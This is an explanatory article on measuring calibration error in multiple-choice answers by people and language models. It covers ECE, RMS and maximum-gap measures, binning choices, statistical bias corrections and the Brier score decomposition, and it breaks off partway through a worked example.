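# Calibration error: measuring whether confidence matches accuracy in multiple-choice answers by people, models and human–model teams

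## What does it mean for confidence to match accuracy?

Calibration is the agreement between how sure someone is of their answers and how often those answers are right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if rain falls on 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain. Psychologists had published many studies of people's calibration by 1980, and machine-learning researchers now apply the same test to neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots. A calibration error measures how far confidence is from accuracy across a set of answers.

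Multiple-choice questions suit this kind of measurement because each answer is either right or wrong. For example, one question in MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, is how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, with the options 75, 76, 22 and 23. The answer is 76, since both ends count. Suppose someone picks 76 and puts the chance of being right at 80%. That 80% is their confidence, which here means the probability that the chosen answer is right, whether a person states it or a computer calculates it. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right over a whole set of questions.

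Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual definition of calibration: of 100 predictions that each carry a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. The same has to hold at every other level of confidence. In symbols,

$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1,}$$

where the vertical bar means "given that". No real respondent meets this condition exactly. Nobody can test it exactly either, because confidence can take any value and a finite set of answers may contain only one at, say, 81.3%. Researchers therefore put answers with similar confidence into a bin, for example everything from 70% to 80%, and compare the average confidence in the bin with the accuracy there.

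### Groups of answers, never one answer

Confidence can be compared with accuracy over a long record of answers, but not for a single answer, which is either right or wrong and so cannot match a confidence of 80%. *Calibration of probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 2013), a review of research up to 1980, starts from the view that a probability is a degree of belief. On that view, a probability is a purely internal state, with no correct value in the outside world to compare it with.

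One confident mistake does not show that a respondent is poorly calibrated, because even a perfectly calibrated one gets an average of one in forty answers wrong at 97.5% confidence. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced MMLU, reports that GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, was 97.5% confident that human body cells contain 23 chromosomes. The right answer is 46; 23 is the number of pairs. The evidence that GPT-3 was poorly calibrated came from groups of answers. In some subjects, its average confidence differed from its accuracy by as much as 24 percentage points.

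### What a guess deserves

Someone who guesses at random among four options will be right 25% of the time on average, so their confidence in each guess should be 25%. If they report 50% confidence because an answer can only be right or wrong, they are overconfident by 25 percentage points.

The probabilities of four options must add up to 100%, so a respondent who picks the most likely option cannot consistently report confidence below the chance level of 25%. A respondent who rules out two options and guesses between the other two should report 50%. The minimum depends on the number of options, which matters when comparing confidence across different tests.

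### How accuracy and calibration come apart

Suppose three people answer the same 100 questions and say how confident they are in each answer. Ada is right on 70 and says 70% every time. Ben is also right on 70, but says 95% every time. Cora is right on only 40 and says 40% every time.

| | Confidence in each answer | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 70% | 70% | 0 points |
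| Ben | 95% | 70% | +25 points |
| Cora | 40% | 40% | 0 points |

Ada and Ben would get the same exam mark, and Cora would get a much lower one. Ada and Cora are both perfectly calibrated, while Ben has a calibration error of 25 points. Neither measure can replace the other, because Cora knows less than Ben but her confidence is a better guide to whether her answers are right.

The last column is the signed gap, which is confidence minus accuracy. It is positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence, so a person who is right 70% of the time but reports 50% confidence has a gap of −20 points. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates the gap the same way. Across its question sets, language models reported 88% confidence on average and were right on 79% of questions, a gap of +9 points.

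### The reliability diagram

Ada, Ben and Cora each use a single level of confidence, so one gap is enough to describe each of them. Real respondents are surer of some answers than others, and they may be overconfident at one level and accurate at another. A reliability diagram shows this by plotting confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis, with a bar or dot for each bin. Perfect calibration is the diagonal from bottom left to top right. Ada's answers would make one dot on the diagonal, and Ben's would make one dot 25 percentage points below it. Bars below the diagonal mean overconfidence, as in the plots in *BaseCal* (2026), and bars above it mean underconfidence.

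*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) plots accuracy against confidence for two OpenAI models on practice material for the United States medical licensing exam. Where GPT-4's average confidence was 0.96, its answers were right 93% of the time, just below the diagonal that marks equal confidence and accuracy. At a similar confidence, GPT-3.5's answers were right 55% of the time, roughly 40 points below the diagonal, so a user who saw only the confidence figures could not have told which model was more accurate.

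The diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin holds, as Guo and colleagues point out. A bar far from the diagonal may represent five answers or five thousand, so it helps to print the number of answers per bin beside the diagram, as they do.

Diagrams by Guo and colleagues compare two networks that sort images into 100 categories. The bars for LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, lie roughly along the diagonal, where confidence equals accuracy. A 110-layer ResNet, a design from 2016, is more accurate, but its average confidence is well above its accuracy. Guo and colleagues suggest an explanation but don't claim to have proved it. Training adjusts a network to put more probability on the correct label. Once the network gets nearly all its training images right, the remaining way to improve its training score is to raise its confidence. In one training run, the error on new images fell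 from 29% to 27% while the quality of the probabilities got worse.

### Where a language model's confidence comes from

A language model computes a probability for every token, meaning a word or piece of a word, that could come next in a text. For a multiple-choice test, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote out the question and its options, ended the text with "Answer:", and recorded the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D. The option with the highest probability counted as the model's answer. If the four probabilities are 0.08, 0.80, 0.07 and 0.05, the answer is B and the confidence is 80%.

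Researchers can also ask the model to write down a percentage, as they would ask a person. The 88% average above is this kind of stated confidence. The two figures are obtained in different ways and can differ, so researchers who report a language model's calibration have to specify which one they used.

The probabilities also depend on how the model was trained. In the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict text. Developers then usually train it on example answers and on people's preferences between answers, which makes it more useful as an assistant. This later stage, called post-training, can damage calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of the model Mistral-7B, judging calibration by the meaning of whole answers instead of by option letters. The original version and a version trained on example answers were better calibrated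 than a version also trained on preferences, which was markedly miscalibrated.

### MMLU and QuALITY

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a test of knowledge, is one of two sets of four-option questions that matter for comparing people, models and the two together. Its 15,908 questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students gathered them from free online sources, such as practice papers for professional exams. Non-specialists whom Hendrycks and colleagues recruited online got 34.5% right, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Their estimate of expert accuracy, about 90%, rests partly on educated guesses. Researchers still use MMLU. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026), for example, analyses the answers of 4,272 models to it. The range of subjects is useful for studying calibration because most respondents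 should be confident in some subjects and doubtful in others.

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) collected 6,737 questions for *QuALITY*, a reading test based on stories and articles averaging about 5,000 tokens. They paid question writers a bonus for each question that careful readers could answer but hurried readers could not. The hurried readers had 40 seconds to search the text and 5 more to choose, and most of them chose wrongly on about half of the final questions. With no time limit, the majority vote of three new readers was right 93.5% of the time. The best program in the 2021 paper scored 55.4%. *A Human-Inspired Reading Agent with Gist Memory of Very Long Contexts* (2024) later reported about 87% on the test's development questions.

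Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) used both sets in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, an early experiment on people who answer with a chatbot's help. They gave participants five minutes per QuALITY question, although reading the story takes 15 to 30 minutes. Most educated adults could answer these questions with enough time, but the limit gives them good reason to be unsure.

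### Two models with nearly the same accuracy

The difference between accuracy and calibration matters in hospitals. Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, tested language models on 1,664 questions about the records of 183 patients who had undergone breast cancer screening, diagnosis or treatment. The models chose from a fixed list of answers for each question. The lists ranged from two options for a yes-or-no question to nineteen for one tumour classification, so the chance level here is not 25%. Confidence was the probability the model assigned to its top option.

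Two of the models came from Meta and had the same size:

| | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 95.7% | 0.123 | −0.123 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95.0% | 0.039 | +0.038 |

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average distance between confidence and accuracy across the bins, with more weight given to bins that contain more answers. An ECE of 0.123 means that this average distance is 12.3 percentage points. The two models' calibration errors differ by a factor of three, although their accuracies differ by about 12 questions out of 1,664. When the same models answered in free text, a statistical test found no significant difference between them.

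For nine models, the multiple-choice accuracies are the same, to the decimal, as the free-text accuracies that the paper's supplement lists for a longer prompt, so there may be a copying error. The near-tie does not depend on these figures, since the main free-text run gave 95.3% and 94.9%.

The signed gaps imply that average confidence was about 83% for Llama-3.1-70B and about 99% for Llama-3.3-70B. A doctor who rechecked every answer with confidence below 90% would probably spend a lot of time confirming correct answers from Llama-3.1-70B. Llama-3.3-70B was overconfident, but by less than Llama-3.1-70B was underconfident. Its average confidence was only 1.2 points short of 100%, and 5% of its answers were wrong. Even if that whole shortfall came from the wrong answers, their average confidence would still be 76%.

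### Why a user needs both numbers

Users can judge from accuracy how often to expect a right answer, and from calibration whether the confidence figure can help them decide which answers to check. Guo and colleagues suggest using confidence this way in automated diagnosis, with the system handing over to a doctor when its confidence is low, and Saukkoriipi and colleagues make the same case for health records.

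A user who rechecks every answer below 90% confidence accepts all of Ben's answers unchecked, expecting 5 errors in 100 but getting 30. The user rightly checks all of Ada's and Cora's answers, although Ada's constant 70% confidence doesn't show which 30 answers are wrong. Cora's lower accuracy means more work for the user, who has 60 answers to correct instead of 30.

Hendrycks and colleagues go further and argue that nobody should trust a model's prediction unless the model is calibrated, which seems too strong. Llama-3.1-70B had a calibration error of 12 points but was still right on nearly 96% of the questions, so a user who accepted every answer would rarely go wrong. Poor calibration does harm when the user wants to accept some answers and check others. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) warns that good calibration may also lead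 people to trust outputs that can still be incorrect. Well-calibrated answers at 90% confidence are wrong one time in ten, so a user who cannot accept that rate still has to check them.

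## How is calibration error calculated from a set of answers?

A reliability diagram shows a gap for each bin, and a calibration error combines those gaps into one number. Researchers combine them in different ways, and one method can give twice the error of another for the same answers.

### Sorting the answers into bins

The calculation starts with two numbers for each question, the confidence in the chosen answer and a score of 1 if that answer was right or 0 if it was wrong. Respondents must give their confidence before they learn the result. In *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of proofs in theoretical computer science, language models report their confidence while they write a proof, and an external checker then accepts or rejects it.

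The next step is to sort the answers into bins by confidence. Sometimes the answer form fixes the bins in advance. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* describes experts who assign each event to one of ten bins, with probabilities such as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so every event in a bin has the same probability. With a language model's computed probabilities, the researcher has to choose the bin boundaries. Guo and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of equal width and put a value on a boundary into the lower bin, so with ten bins, a confidence of exactly 80% goes into the bin from 70% to 80%.

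The researcher then finds the accuracy and the average confidence in each bin, and subtracts one from the other.

Suppose a respondent answers 100 four-option questions and picks one of five confidence levels each time:

| Confidence | Answers | Right answers | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10 | 3 | 30% | −5 points |
| 42% | 10 | 5 | 50% | −8 points |
| 60% | 20 | 13 | 65% | −5 points |
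| 80% | 20 | 15 | 75% | +5 points |
| 100% | 40 | 34 | 85% | +15 points |

The respondent is right on 70 of the 100 questions, and their average confidence is 74.7%. The signed gap is therefore +4.7 points, which looks like mild overconfidence because opposite errors partly cancel in the overall average. The table shows that the respondent is underconfident on the 40 harder-looking questions and clearly overconfident when "certain".

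### Averaging the gaps

The usual measures take the absolute value of each gap or square it, so that positive and negative gaps don't cancel. In the formulas below, $n$ is the total number of answers, $B$ is the number of bins, and $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$. $\text{acc}_b$ and $\text{conf}_b$ are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin.

Expected calibration error (ECE) gives each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers:

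$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

In the example, ECE is 0.1 × 5 + 0.1 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.4 × 15 = 9.3 points. Guo and colleagues made ECE their main measure and credit it to Naeini and others, who proposed it in 2015. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) also credits Naeini and others, and says the measure led to a surge of work on better-calibrated neural networks.

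A simpler option is to give every bin the same weight, however many answers it holds:

$$\text{Unweighted mean} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

In this example, the unweighted mean is (5 + 8 + 5 + 5 + 15) / 5 = 7.6 points. It is lower than the ECE because the bin with the largest error also holds the most answers, so that bin accounts for 65% of the ECE but only 39% of the unweighted mean.

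The root-mean-square version goes back to weighting by number of answers, but it squares each gap first and takes the square root of the average at the end:

$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left(\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right)^2}$$

The squared gaps average 108.9, and the square root of that is 10.4 points. Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so the bin at 100% now accounts for 83% of the total before the root is taken. The RMS error equals the ECE if the gaps in all bins are the same size, whatever their sign, and is larger otherwise. *AugMix* (2019), a paper on image classifiers, notes that the square of the RMS error is one component of the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome.

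Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) used the RMS version in *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. They asked language models for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%, then calculated the error with code that Dan Hendrycks and others had published in 2022. All the models they tested at the time had errors above 70 points. Only 24% of the questions are multiple-choice, but the arithmetic is the same for any answer that is either right or wrong.

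The last measure ignores every bin except the worst:

$$\text{Maximum gap} = \max_{b}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

The largest gap in the example is 15 points. Guo and colleagues call this the maximum calibration error and recommend it for high-risk uses, where someone may want to limit the worst case. The University of Washington course note *calibration error comparison* uses the same name but multiplies each gap by the bin's share of the answers before taking the maximum. By that definition, the example scores 0.4 × 15 = 6 points, which is lower than its ECE.

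The 100 answers have now produced five numbers:

| Measure | Value | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Signed gap | +4.7 points | Whether the respondent is too sure or not sure enough overall |
| Unweighted mean | 7.6 points | How far off a typical confidence level is |
| ECE | 9.3 points | How far off the confidence level is for a typical answer |
| RMS error | 10.4 points | The same as ECE, with extra weight on large gaps |
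| Maximum gap | 15 points | How far off the worst confidence level is |

For a general description, it is probably best to report ECE, which measures the size of the miscalibration, with the signed gap, which shows its direction. For someone who plans to accept only answers marked 100%, the relevant figure is the 15 points for that bin.

Cora had no calibration error despite her low accuracy, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives two more extreme cases, using calibration error as measured in Humanity's Last Exam. A model that always reports 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero if all its answers are wrong and 100 points if they are all right.

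### How the choice of bins changes the result

Merging the bins at 60% and 80% in the example gives one bin of 40 answers with an average confidence of 70%. Of those answers, 28 are right, which is also 70%, so the merged bin has no gap and the ECE falls from 9.3 to 7.3 points. If all 100 answers go into one bin, the ECE is the size of the signed gap, 4.7 points. Merging two bins never raises the ECE, and always lowers it when one is overconfident and the other underconfident.

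Researchers set the bin boundaries in two main ways. One is to make all bins the same width, as Guo and colleagues did with 15 bins that each cover about 6.7 percentage points. Some of these bins may be empty or nearly empty. On a four-option test, for example, a model's confidence in its top option is at least 25%, so the three lowest bins, which cover 0 to 20%, are always empty.

The other way is to sort the answers by confidence and put the same number in each bin. *AugMix* uses bins of 100 predictions, and *AssertBench* (2025), a test of language models' self-assertion, uses bins of 50. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, a study of computer diagnosis from tissue images, uses 15 bins of equal count because equal-width bins can leave the high-confidence end empty when one class is much more common than the other.

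Equal-count bins cause a problem when many answers share the same confidence, as often happens when people or models state round numbers. With bins of ten, the example's 40 answers at 100% would fill four bins, but their confidence doesn't determine which answers go in which bin. If the four bins contain 2, 2, 1 and 1 of the six wrong answers, the gaps are 20, 20, 10 and 10 points. If all six are in one bin, the gaps are 60, 0, 0 and 0. The average gap is 15 points either way, so the ECE doesn't change, but the RMS error over these 40 answers is 15.8 points in the first case and 30 in the second. A researcher who uses stated confidence, equal-count bins and the RMS formula should keep tied answers together or shuffle them several times and average the results.

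### The five-bin rule of Bowman and colleagues

The confidence levels in the example come from an experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people answered MMLU and QuALITY questions with and without a chatbot. Participants chose an answer and then marked their confidence on a five-point scale. The researchers wanted one calibration measure for people, the model and people using the model, so they used the same five bins for all three, with centres at 25% (the chance level), 42%, 60%, 80% and 100%.

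Their rule differs from ECE in two ways. They average the gaps over the bins without weighting by the number of answers. They also measure each gap from the centre of the bin, whereas Guo and colleagues measure it from the average confidence of the answers in the bin. For example, if 39% of the predictions in the 42% bin are right, that bin contributes 3 points. The example respondent would score 7.6 points by this rule.

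The second difference has no effect for people, because the confidence they give with each answer always equals a bin's centre. A model's confidence can fall between centres. Suppose the 40 answers in the top bin came from a model with an average confidence of 92%, and 34 of them were right as before. Accuracy would be 7 points below the average confidence but still 15 below the bin's centre. The five-bin error would therefore stay at 7.6 points, whereas calculating it from average confidence would give 6.0.

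Even a perfectly calibrated model can therefore get an error above zero. If each answer goes into the bin with the nearest centre, answers at 91% confidence count as 100%, so a model that is right on exactly 91% of them has a 9-point gap in that bin. The rounding can also hide miscalibration. If all the answers at 91% were correct, the gap would be zero, even though the model was underconfident by 9 points. A difference of a few points between people and models may come from this rounding, even though the five-bin rule makes them look directly comparable.

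Equal weights also make the result sensitive to bins with few answers. If one more of the ten guesses at 25% had been right, the unweighted mean in the example would rise from 7.6 to 9.6 points, while the ECE would rise from 9.3 to 10.3. If nobody uses one of the five levels, a researcher who uses the unweighted mean also has to choose between dividing by five, which treats the empty bin as perfectly calibrated, and dividing by four, which leaves it out.

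Weighting the bins equally is reasonable for testing whether people use the whole scale sensibly. If a respondent marks "100%" on nearly every question, their ECE depends almost entirely on that one level. But a five-bin error and an ECE are different quantities, and converting one into the other requires the number of answers and the accuracy in each bin.

### Scoring the chosen answer or all the options

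So far, each question has contributed one confidence figure, the one for the chosen answer. But a language model gives a probability to every option, and a researcher can treat each probability as a separate prediction that is either right or wrong. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) do this with MMLU in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They take four confidence figures from each question, one for the correct option and three for the wrong ones. They then sort the figures from all the questions into ten bins of equal width and apply the ordinary ECE formula.

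Scoring the probability of every option also shows how a model behaves at low confidence. A good model should give a high probability to the right option and low probabilities to the wrong ones, and scoring only the chosen answer tests just the highest of these.

The two methods can give very different figures for the same model. Suppose a model always gives 90% to its chosen option and 3.3% to each of the other three, and is right 60% of the time. The gap for the chosen option is 30 points. If the correct answer is equally likely to be any of the other three options when the model is wrong, each of them is correct 13.3% of the time, a gap of 10 points. The average over the four options is (30 + 10 + 10 + 10) / 4 = 15 points, half the gap for the chosen option alone.

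With $k$ options and the same even split, the error over all options is $2/k$ times the error on the chosen answer, so the two are equal when there are only two options. The longest list in the Finnish hospital study had nineteen options. With that many, a 30-point gap would shrink to about 3 points, because the average would include many options to which the model gave almost no probability.

Scoring all options can also reveal errors that scoring only the chosen answer misses. For example, suppose a model gives its four options 60%, 40%, 0% and 0%, and its first choice is right 60% of the time. Its error on the chosen answer is zero. But if the correct answer is always one of the last two options when the first choice is wrong, the gaps are 0, 40, 20 and 20 points, which average to an error of 20 points over all options. This matters to a doctor who wants to know which other diagnoses remain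 possible, but not to a user who consults only the top answer.

Under all-option scoring, the signed gap is always zero when the four probabilities add up to 100%, because their average is 25% and exactly one option in four is right. Overconfidence then appears only in the separate bins. The signed gap can differ from zero if the researcher asks the model about each option separately, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues do in a later experiment, because the four figures then don't have to add up to 100%. A model that gives each option 70% has a signed gap of +45 points.

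The chosen-answer figure is the better guide to whether to rely on an answer, because it describes the answer that the user sees. It is also the only figure available for most experiments with people, who usually state their confidence only in the answer they choose. Comparisons between people and a language model should therefore score the model on its chosen answer too.

### What a paper has to report

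Two results reported under the same measure name may not be comparable, because the answers can be binned differently. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, cite Humanity's Last Exam for the RMS error and calculate it with 20 equal-width bins. *TCSAlgBench* also follows Humanity's Last Exam, but it uses the released code with a setting of 40, which is the number of answers per bin in the *AssertBench* version of the calculation. *TCSAlgBench* prints the formula, the number of answers (398) and the settings, so another researcher could repeat the calculation.

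A paper should state the following:

- The source of the confidence, including the exact prompt if the respondent stated it.
- The set of questions, the number of options and the rule for marking an answer right.
- The treatment of refusals and unfinished answers. Matta and colleagues leave both out, which can change the accuracy as well as the error.
- Whether the score covers the chosen answer or every option.
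- The formula, the number of bins and their boundaries, and whether the gap starts from the average confidence or the centre of the bin.
- Whether the figure comes from one pool of answers or is an average over separate groups. The oral cancer study calculates the error for each held-out group of images first, because overestimates in one group could cancel underestimates in another.

Changing the prompt alone can greatly change the calibration error. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, found that o3 had an RMS error of 24 points on simple mathematics problems. When they added a request to explain the confidence score, the error fell to 9 points, while accuracy barely changed, from 96.7% to 96.9%.

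A table showing the number of answers, average confidence and accuracy in each bin is more useful than any single measure. Readers can use it to calculate all five measures and can merge bins to match another paper's, but they cannot split them.

Readers can also check a reported RMS error against accuracy and average confidence. If each bin's gap is the difference between its average confidence and its accuracy, and the bin weights add up to one, the RMS error cannot be smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy. Han and colleagues report that OpenAI's o1 was right on 8.0% of Humanity's Last Exam with an average confidence of 93%, so its RMS error should be at least 85 points, but they give 83. Their figures for o3-mini and o4-mini are also 2 to 3 points too low, which is more than rounding can explain. The calculation may have left out a bin, since omitting one that held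 one answer in 25 would turn 85 into 83, or the averages may cover slightly different sets of answers. The discrepancy hardly matters for o1, which was extremely overconfident by either figure, but it could reverse the order of two models whose errors are only a couple of points apart.

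## What can a calibration error hide or exaggerate?

Every calibration error is calculated from a limited number of answers, so part of it is due to chance. The usual formulas count every gap between confidence and accuracy as positive, so chance gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out. As a result, even a perfectly calibrated respondent will score above zero on almost any real test. A respondent can also score zero while giving confidence ratings that don't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones.

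### How much error chance produces

Take a perfectly calibrated respondent who gives 20 answers at each of the five confidence levels in the experiment by Bowman and colleagues. At 80% confidence, the respondent should get 16 of the 20 right on average, but will often get 14 or 18, and either result is a gap of 10 points. If $p$ is the confidence and $m$ is the number of answers at that level, the accuracy has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$. The average size of a normally distributed error is about 0.80 times its standard deviation, so

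$$\text{expected gap} \approx 0.80\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

| Confidence | Expected gap, 20 answers per level | Expected gap, 80 answers per level |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7.7 points | 3.9 points |
| 42% | 8.8 points | 4.4 points |
| 60% | 8.7 points | 4.4 points |
| 80% | 7.1 points | 3.6 points |
| 100% | 0 points | 0 points |
| Unweighted mean | 6.5 points | 3.2 points |

Quadrupling the number of answers only halves the calibration error that arises by chance. This error also varies between tests, with a standard deviation of about 2.5 points at 20 answers per confidence level, so a perfectly calibrated respondent could still have a measured error of 9 or 10 points.

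The respondent in the 100-answer example had an ECE of 9.3 points. A perfectly calibrated respondent who used each level as often (10, 10, 20, 20 and 40 times) would still have an average ECE of about 5.5 points by chance. At the four lower levels, the gaps were 5, 8, 5 and 5 points, all smaller than chance would produce on average. The apparent underconfidence on the harder-looking questions may therefore be luck. The overconfidence at 100% is real, because a perfectly calibrated respondent never gets an answer wrong at that level.

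### Too few bins or too many

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) measured this bias by simulation in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. They fitted curves to the outputs of ten image classifiers and generated artificial answers from the curves. Since they knew the curves, they also knew the true calibration error and could compare it with the measured one. The usual method, with 15 bins of equal width, was most biased when the simulated model was perfectly calibrated.

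They also simulated how many answers a researcher needs to detect miscalibration, with confidence spread evenly from 0 to 1. With fewer than 500 answers, the true error had to be above 10 points for reliable detection, and detecting an error of 2 points took more than 10,000 answers. A model that is nearly always close to 100% sure would probably need fewer answers, because chance gaps between confidence and accuracy are smaller near 100%.

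Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that binning can also make the error look too small. Averaging within a bin lets errors of opposite sign cancel, so with unlimited data the binned error cannot exceed the true one. In the most extreme case they constructed, the binned error is zero but the true RMS error is at least 49 points. They found a smaller gap in a real image classifier whose confidence they had already adjusted to improve calibration. On 25,000 test images, the binned error was about 2 points with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that.

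When a researcher has few answers, wide bins hide real errors, but narrow ones add noise. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the number of answers, and that bins with equal numbers of answers gave less bias than bins of equal width.

These choices can change which method looks best. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* compares eight ways of adjusting an image classifier's confidence, using 32 versions of the calibration error on the same predictions. Temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by a single factor, ranked first by ordinary ECE. It ranked fifth when the only change to the formula was to put an equal number of predictions in each bin.

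### Corrections and intervals

Meteorologists had already worked out a correction for the squared error by 2012. Kumar and colleagues brought it to machine learning and showed that it needs fewer answers for the same precision. The correction subtracts an estimate of the noise from each bin's squared gap:

$$\text{corrected squared error} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\left[(\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b)^2 - \frac{\text{acc}_b(1-\text{acc}_b)}{n_b-1}\right]$$

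With the correction, the number of answers needed grows with the square root of the number of bins rather than in proportion to the number of bins. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020) reports a simulation in which the true error was zero and the corrected estimates were closer to zero than the uncorrected ones.

The correction is right on average over many tests, but it can be badly wrong on a single small set of answers. In the 100-answer example, it reduces the squared error from 0.0109 to 0.0001, so the RMS error drops from 10.4 points to 1.0. The bin at 100% still contributes 0.0077, but the other four bins together contribute −0.0076 because their gaps happened to be smaller than chance usually produces. An error of 1 point is almost certainly too low for someone who was wrong on 6 of 40 "certain" answers.

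Roelofs and colleagues proposed a different remedy, which assumes that accuracy rises with confidence. They start with two equal-count bins, add more until accuracy falls from one bin to the next, and then use the last number of bins before that happened. In simulations based on real classifiers, this method had about 30% less bias than the meteorologists' correction, but it had more bias when the simulated model was perfectly calibrated. When used to choose among three ways of adjusting confidence, it led to the same choice as their best estimate of the true error for seven of ten models, compared with three for ordinary ECE.

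Researchers should also give an interval around the error. The usual method is the bootstrap, in which they repeatedly draw a new set of answers at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculate the error each time. Kumar and colleagues used 1,000 draws for their 90% intervals. When each participant answers several questions, drawing participants with all their answers is safer than drawing single answers, because one person's answers tend to share the same bias.

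Bootstrapping doesn't remove the upward bias in calibration error, because resampling adds more noise to data that is already noisy. A confidence interval for an uncorrected calibration error will usually lie above zero even if the respondent is perfectly calibrated. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) gives a formula for the squared calibration error that avoids this problem when there are enough answers.

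When the only question is whether a respondent is miscalibrated, a statistical test is more direct than a calibration error. *T-Cal* (2022) develops such a test and compares its results with corrected calibration errors for several image classifiers. It finds no clear relation between the two, so a small corrected error is poor evidence that a model would pass the test.

### Opposite errors in the same bin

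*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* includes a short program that shows how much overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel within a bin. A model makes 1,000 predictions on two-option questions. It gives 52% confidence to 450 of them, which are all wrong, and 58% to the other 550, which are all right. With ten equal-width bins, all the predictions fall in the same bin, where average confidence is 55.3% and accuracy is 55%, so the ECE is 0.3 percentage points. If the two groups had separate bins, it would be 46.5 points.

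Narrower bins would expose that error, but they can't separate answers given with the same confidence. Suppose someone answers 100 history questions and 100 law questions, all at 80% confidence, and gets 95 of the history questions right but only 65 of the law questions. Overall they are right on 160 of 200, exactly 80%, so the calibration error is zero. But they are underconfident by 15 points in history and overconfident by 15 in law, so their confidence would mislead a client who asks only about law.

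The remedy is to calculate the error within each subject, or within any other group that matters to users. A stronger requirement, called multicalibration, is that confidence should match accuracy in each of many overlapping groups. It came from research on fairness, where a risk score may be right on average for the whole population but too high for one part of it.

The method of calculation can make a large difference to the calibration error. In one test in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, an adjusted image classifier had an ECE of 0.7 points, but the error was 2.1 points when the researchers calculated it separately for each of the ten categories and averaged the results.

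But calibration error is noisier in smaller groups. If a test has 100 questions per subject, spread evenly over the five confidence levels, a perfectly calibrated respondent will still have an average calibration error of 6.5 points in each subject. So some of the rise from pooled to per-subject error is always due to chance. A researcher with small groups would do better to report each subject's signed gap with an interval, because one average per subject is much less noisy than five bins.

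### The respondent who always says 70%

Ada, from the first section, said 70% on every question and was right on 70 of 100, so her calibration error is zero. Kumar and colleagues give a similar example of a perfectly calibrated but useless model, which sorts equal numbers of dog and cat pictures and reports 50% for every picture.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower scores are better. It can distinguish Ada from a respondent whose confidence is more informative. Ada's 70 right answers each contribute $(1-0.7)^2 = 0.09$ and her 30 wrong ones each contribute $0.7^2 = 0.49$, so her score is 0.210. The respondent in the 100-answer example also got 70 right and has a better Brier score, 0.191, despite an ECE of 9.3 points.

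A formula that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 explains why. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) derives it in two steps. Start with a single bin in which every answer has confidence $c$ and a share $a$ of the answers is right. The average squared difference in that bin is

$$a(1-c)^2 + (1-a)c^2 = a(1-a) + (a-c)^2.$$

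The term $(a-c)^2$ is the squared gap between accuracy and confidence. The term $a(1-a)$ is the variance of the outcomes in the bin, which would remain even if the gap were zero. The second step uses the fact that the average variance within bins equals the total variance minus the variance between bins. Writing $\bar a$ for overall accuracy, we get

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}} - \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\text{acc}_b-\bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b)^2}_{\text{reliability}}$$

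The formula is exact when all answers in a bin have the same confidence, as they do here. "Reliability" is the square of the RMS error. The name is unfortunate because a higher value means worse calibration. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) uses the clearer term "miscalibration".

For the 100-answer example, the three terms are:

- **Uncertainty:** 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.210.
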